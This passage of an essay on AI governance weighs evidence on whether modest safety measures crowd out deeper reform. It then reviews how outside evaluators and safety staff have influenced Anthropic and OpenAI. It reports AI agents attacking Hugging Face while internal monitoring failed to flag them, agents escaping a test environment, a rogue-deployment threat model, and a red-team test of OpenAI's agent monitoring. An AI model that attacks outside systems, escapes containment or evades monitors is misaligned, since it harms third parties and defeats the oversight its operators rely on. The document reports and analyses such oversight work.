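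Ghasemi and colleagues ran similar experiments and found no such effect. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. One group saw eight individual measures and two systemic ones, another saw the reverse, and a third saw five of each. In the second, about 625 Australians rated eight individual policies, rated eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. Support for systemic policies was about the same in every group.

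Participants in the earlier study had to suggest policies of their own before giving their opinions, which may have kept them thinking about the examples they had just seen. The newer experiments are good evidence that people can hear about small remedies without losing interest in large ones. But they didn't repeat the 2019 test, because participants never had to decide whether to adopt a tax when a nudge was also available. It is still quite possible that a cheap remedy weakens support for an expensive one when people must decide whether to adopt it.

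### Learning about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It wouldn't remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming, so it resembles mitigation in the AI debate more closely than a nudge does. Critics have long feared that even discussing it would make people less willing to cut emissions, a danger they call moral hazard.

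Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, tested this with 2,509 Americans. Everyone read an explanation of global warming. Some then read about the risks and benefits of geoengineering, some about the need to cut emissions, some about both, and some about neither. Average support for eight policies to reduce emissions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Those who read about geoengineering but not about cutting emissions became more worried about global warming, perhaps because the idea of spraying chemicals into the sky made the situation sound desperate.

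Several other experiments also found little sign of moral hazard:

- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans a chance to donate to climate charities and click on petitions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on what they did or on the policies they supported.
- Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. Mentioning geoengineering mostly made them neither more nor less willing to support an environmental charity, except when the messengers or claims were extreme.
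- Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that information about geoengineering made Americans more likely to support a carbon tax. Antoan and colleagues warn that the analysis adjusted for answers given after people had read the information, which can bias the result.
- In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups had to decide how much to cut emissions and whether to use geoengineering. Having the option didn't make them cut less.

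A 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues, described by Antoan's team, is an important exception. A very optimistic account, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change, reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate account didn't. This fits the carbon tax experiments, in which crowding out disappeared once people knew how little the nudge would do. Support for deeper change seems to depend at least as much on how a partial remedy is described as on the remedy itself.

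Andrews and colleagues found another effect in a game played for money. Players who set policy were less willing to use geoengineering because they expected it to make others relax their efforts, but the others didn't. People who avoid AI safety work because it might reassure the public could be making the same mistake. The climate studies can't establish whether they are, but the results are a good reason to measure how much the work reassures the public before giving it up.

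### When protection encourages risk

Crowding out differs from risk compensation, in which people who feel protected behave more dangerously, as when a driver puts on a seat belt and then speeds. An example of crowding out is a voter who hears about seat belts and stops supporting better roads.

Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a given crash, but belted drivers crash 20% more often. Driver deaths still fall by 40% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if their deaths rise in line with crashes, 20% more of them die.

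In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that American law required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that other effects, including riskier driving, had cancelled out virtually all the benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died. Sunstein points out that Peltzman found the rules useless overall, though people often cite him as showing that they did more harm than good.

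In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reached a more favourable conclusion about seat belt laws, using data on belt use in each American state. The laws increased belt use, which reduced deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. If wearing belts had made drivers more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase.

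AI companies have more reason to compensate than drivers do. Few people put on a seat belt so they can speed, but a company may add safeguards so that it can release a more dangerous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The public, like pedestrians, bears much of the risk without making the decision. The seat belt results are therefore weak reassurance about AI companies, although they show that compensation needn't cancel a safety measure's benefit.

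### Reforms that make further reform easier

The French philosopher André Gorz proposed a way to judge partial measures in *Strategy for Labor* (1964), a book for European socialists and trade unionists. He distinguished reformist reforms, which are limited to what the existing system can easily accommodate, from non-reformist reforms, which start from what people need and shift power so that further changes become easier. A housing programme could be either. The state would strengthen private developers if it paid them to build the homes, but would weaken their hold on housing if it took over the land and ran construction as a public service.

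A company that voluntarily filters out requests for help with biological weapons adds a useful safeguard but gives no one else more power, so Gorz would probably have called the filter a reformist reform. The company decides how strict the filter is and can weaken it when a competitor gains ground. Anthropic's reversal on deleting customers' data showed how competition can undo this kind of decision.

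Compulsory outside evaluation could do more to bring about deeper change. A government that required it would need trained staff, legal access to the companies and regular information about their models, all of which it could later use to enforce a pause or a limit on computing power. An evaluation might also reveal a danger that justified stronger rules.

But compulsory evaluation can also stabilise the system. If evaluators can only issue certificates, a company gets official approval and carries on, as Westover fears and as Chen suggests with his comparison to police reform. The outcome depends on details such as who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish their findings, and whether anyone can stop a model's training because of those findings.

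If a voluntary filter proves affordable, like the cheap measures Karnofsky wants rivals to copy, it can also lead to stronger rules, because legislators could then require it of every company. A measure's effect therefore depends partly on whether anyone is ready to make it law.

Gorz's distinction helps people ask better questions about a reform, but it doesn't predict the answers. The plastic bag charge seems to have made people more willing to accept other rules, but a single charge on shopping bags is weak evidence for what would happen after a law on AI evaluation.

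### What surveys show about AI

Researchers could test whether AI safety measures weaken demand for deeper change by telling some people about the measures, telling others nothing, and asking everyone whether they support regulation or a pause. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes fairly close. The researchers asked people to imagine working for a company whose AI had feelings. They told some participants that safeguards against the AI's suffering were in place and some that they weren't, then asked about support for the project rather than for laws.

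The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters' support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered standards as an alternative. This does not necessarily show crowding out, because offering an alternative invites people to pick a favourite, whereas people in the carbon tax experiments could have both policies. Voters also still wanted rules. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules, and voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

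Safety work might also reduce support for regulation by increasing trust in AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people in a 2023 American survey who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Where there is a link, it may be because people who already dislike regulation are more likely to trust companies.

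AI companies may not have much public trust to exploit. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43% of respondents said the rules AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public. People this suspicious seem unlikely to drop their demands for deeper change because a company has announced a new filter.

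### From climate policy to AI

Most of these studies measured what ordinary people said within minutes of reading something. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, a guide to research on reflecting sunlight, warns that individual attitudes reveal little about how corporations and industry groups might behave. This limitation matters more for AI, where a few executives and officials make many of the decisions. The participants most like those officials were the policy school graduates, and the nudge reduced their support for the carbon tax about as much as it did everyone else's.

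The costs also fall on different people. Voters pay a carbon tax through higher prices, which gives them a reason to hope that a nudge will be enough. A limit on training the most powerful models would mostly cost AI companies and their investors, at least at first. The public might therefore be less tempted by a cheaper substitute, while company leaders, and governments that want to win the AI race, would be more tempted.

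Even if a safeguard crowds out some support for deeper reform, it may be worth having. Suppose AI would do 100 units of harm, and a deep reform that would prevent 80% of it has a 30% chance of passing. The expected harm is 76 units. A safeguard that prevents part of the harm whether or not the reform passes is worthwhile unless it makes the reform much less likely.

| Share of harm the safeguard prevents | The chance of reform must stay above |
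|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 6% |

If the chance of reform fell in the same proportion as support for the carbon tax in the first experiment, it would drop from 30% to about 24%. The 10% safeguard would still reduce expected harm, but the 2% safeguard would increase it. Political change doesn't follow opinion this neatly, but the example shows why weak, heavily publicized safeguards deserve the most suspicion.

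Telling people how little the nudge would achieve restored their support for the tax. There is no comparable figure for most AI safeguards, because nobody knows how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can still be open about the limits of their methods, as Marks was.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing the effectiveness of small steps accurately and presenting them as steps towards a larger goal. She also favours steps that have a large effect and closely resemble the policies people will need to support later. A company following this advice would say, when announcing a new filter, which dangers it doesn't address and which law should make it mandatory for everyone, though its marketing department might prefer to leave those details out.

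## What safety staff have and have not changed inside the companies

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both joined Anthropic partly because they thought insiders could improve how an AI company behaves. People who fear AI have worked with the leading companies from the start, so their record is evidence of whether insiders can do this.

### Founders and funders

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that nobody has done more to speed up AI than the people who warned about it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. When Dario and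 Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, they cited the AI safety movement's ideas about alignment. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's biggest donors, soon invested $500 million in Anthropic.

Landau-Taylor says all this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether warning people about AI might inspire them to build it faster. Both thought this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He thinks warning governments will repeat the mistake, because a government that believes AI is the key to the future will develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt.

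The money and the introductions are documented, but it is harder to say how AI would have developed without them. Google invented the type of network behind today's chatbots but hurried to sell a chatbot only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which suggests that founding OpenAI sped up AI development. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he accuses the movement of failing by its own standards rather than of endangering the world.

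The seat on OpenAI's board gave the movement formal power. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Karnofsky, took his place, and in November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Landau-Taylor calls this a failed attempt by the safety movement to remove Altman. The board's stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid with it, so the episode is an imperfect test of what safety advocates can do. But it shows that directors may be unable to enforce a decision that the staff reject.

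### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

More recent efforts have relied on access to information rather than votes. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and has let METR review several. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the second version on March 3, and METR expected the company to update the public report to match.

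In May, METR (2026) was more critical of an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6 was too small and its questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests had found that the model wasn't capable enough. Again, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

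These reviews exposed mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but the second one gave the company no reason to delay anything, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic could also veto the publication of METR's review or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The company did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its comments.

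The terms improved in the autumn. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive the access Amodei had promised outside evaluators in September. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

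METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

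Anthropic could still decide which evidence the public saw, though METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the study at all, but wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, an office it shares with some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. These ties don't seem to have made METR lenient about Anthropic's August risk report, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell what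 a friendly reviewer has left out.

### A factor of two

According to the public August report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

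The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

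The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In November METR estimated the speed-up on one index of model capability at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the August figure was about as uncertain, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true speed-up was above two was about 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance, but the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two.

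In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly three months after METR began its study.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors, could also have acted sooner. Its members can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they hadn't done so for the August report.

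Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also thinks doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Models improve because of better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods speed up, they must advance about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the required increase at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

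Cotra says it is as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside. On that estimate, METR's eleven weeks equalled about two years of work at the old speed, so an outside check that takes a few months could be out of date before anyone reads it. The calculation is very uncertain, as she says. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and at 1.3 times Anthropic would be well short of the threshold, based on what it had observed.

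### After Anthropic met its threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its stock market flotation documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings days later. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

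METR's findings may have led Anthropic to make this statement sooner. But investors can sue a company that omits something important from such a filing, so Anthropic's lawyers had their own reason to include it.

The statement didn't stop Anthropic's research. Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run the same month, but he presented them as part of his wider plan for pacing, and Lifland expects them to gain days or weeks. So meeting the threshold mainly warned outsiders, which is useful only if someone outside the company can act on the warning.

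In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Zarkesh says the company has since dropped this kind of unilateral promise. OpenAI loosened its safety policy in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

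Competition is the obvious explanation for both revisions. Some safety staff may have supported them, since a promise the company wouldn't keep under pressure gives false comfort. But afterward, employees who wanted their company to stop had less to hold it to.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also warned about AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

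When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing, according to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026). Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run models internally before they have tested them much or switched on the safeguards. OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, so it must have known about the general danger.

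On July 21 one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research began a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including to OpenAI's internal code and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. The two researchers gave the company a 61-page report on how much of its agents' activity it monitored and how robust the monitoring was. They found several weaknesses. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which models learn from rewards) when the test began.

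OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, although METR hadn't evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

This is probably the most useful practical change that outside reviewers have helped bring about, though OpenAI was already changing the system when they arrived about a week after the attack. The attack had given the company a reason to hurry, and the review probably helped it see what to fix.

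Better monitoring can give a company grounds to stop development, but doesn't slow it by itself. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training in late September, for the second time in three months, and disclosed that agents had escaped from another test environment. Both pauses followed real incidents rather than advice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

That autumn OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. About a week later they wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead the work on making the case that models were safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the petition by AI company employees made popular. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose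 reasoning people couldn't monitor.

OpenAI's side appears in the letter only through the allegations the three respond to. One allegation concerned a leak to *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. All three denied being the source and said the article had undermined their own work. Another allegation was that they had dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't allow. They replied that OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

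Wang also had access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a memo to the board, which the three said nobody had raised with them.

Outsiders can't settle these claims from the letter. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to describe their own conduct favourably. But whoever was right, employees who help outside reviewers have to share information with them, and if they don't know what they are allowed to share, they may share nothing.

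The three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for this work and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. They also wanted it to avoid any development that made its models harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares at least part of that last concern and has said publicly that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning is fragile and getting worse.

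David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports said he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which partly supports its reply. Robinson's resignation is evidence of what one senior employee thought, but there is little sign that it changed OpenAI's plans.

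| Case | Who applied the pressure | What changed | Did it slow development? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | Reviewers exposed errors, and METR expected corrections | No sign that it did | Good on the errors, weaker on the corrections |
| Embedded evaluators | METR, outside critics and Amodei himself | More access and no veto over conclusions | Not directly | Good; the company and the evaluators agree on the main facts |
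| OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood, after a serious incident | OpenAI monitors much more of its training and testing | Not by itself | Good on the change, weak on its cause |
| Anthropic's threshold | METR, and perhaps the rules on share offerings | Anthropic said it had met the threshold | By weeks at most, if at all | Good on the statement, weak on its effects |
| Looser safety policies | Probably competitors | Weaker promises | No; they removed a possible brake | Good on the changes, weak on the motives |
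| Dismissals at OpenAI | OpenAI's management | Three people lost their jobs, and others may be afraid to speak | No sign that they did | Mostly the account of those dismissed |
| Robinson's resignation | Robinson | OpenAI defended its record | No sign that it did | Thin |

The public record may understate what people inside the companies achieve. An employee who persuades a manager to drop a dangerous experiment usually can't tell anyone, whereas METR publishes its reviews and a resignation makes the news. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public case of a company stopping a release because of its own tests. There may be other cases unknown to outsiders, but defenders of inside work can't expect critics to count them.

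### Moving from inside to outside

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building and want to do what is right for the world. They feel trapped, he says, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

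He would count it as a win just to hold AI progress at its present pace. He expects that engineers could build the technical systems needed for this. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently face antitrust lawsuits, and politicians lack the will to act. He doubts they will act while people outside the companies can't see what is happening inside. A company could lose control of its systems, or AI could start improving itself extremely fast, without the public ever knowing.

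Anthropic's August risk report fits this explanation quite well, since the public version was more reassuring than the private one. But METR could reveal this only because Anthropic let it see the private version, so Benton still depends on the companies' cooperation after his move.

His move also illustrates Gyges's complaint. American auditing rules would bar a former employee from auditing a company's accounts from any period when he worked there. AI evaluators who have never worked at a frontier company may be more independent, but they are less likely to know which records to ask for. METR could reduce the conflict by assigning Benton to other companies first, though it would then make less use of what he knows about Anthropic.

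Benton says that no organisation can do this alone. He wants the public to demand that companies report incidents and near misses, meet minimum standards in their safety policies and let independent assessors check that they do. METR can recommend all of this but cannot make a company comply.
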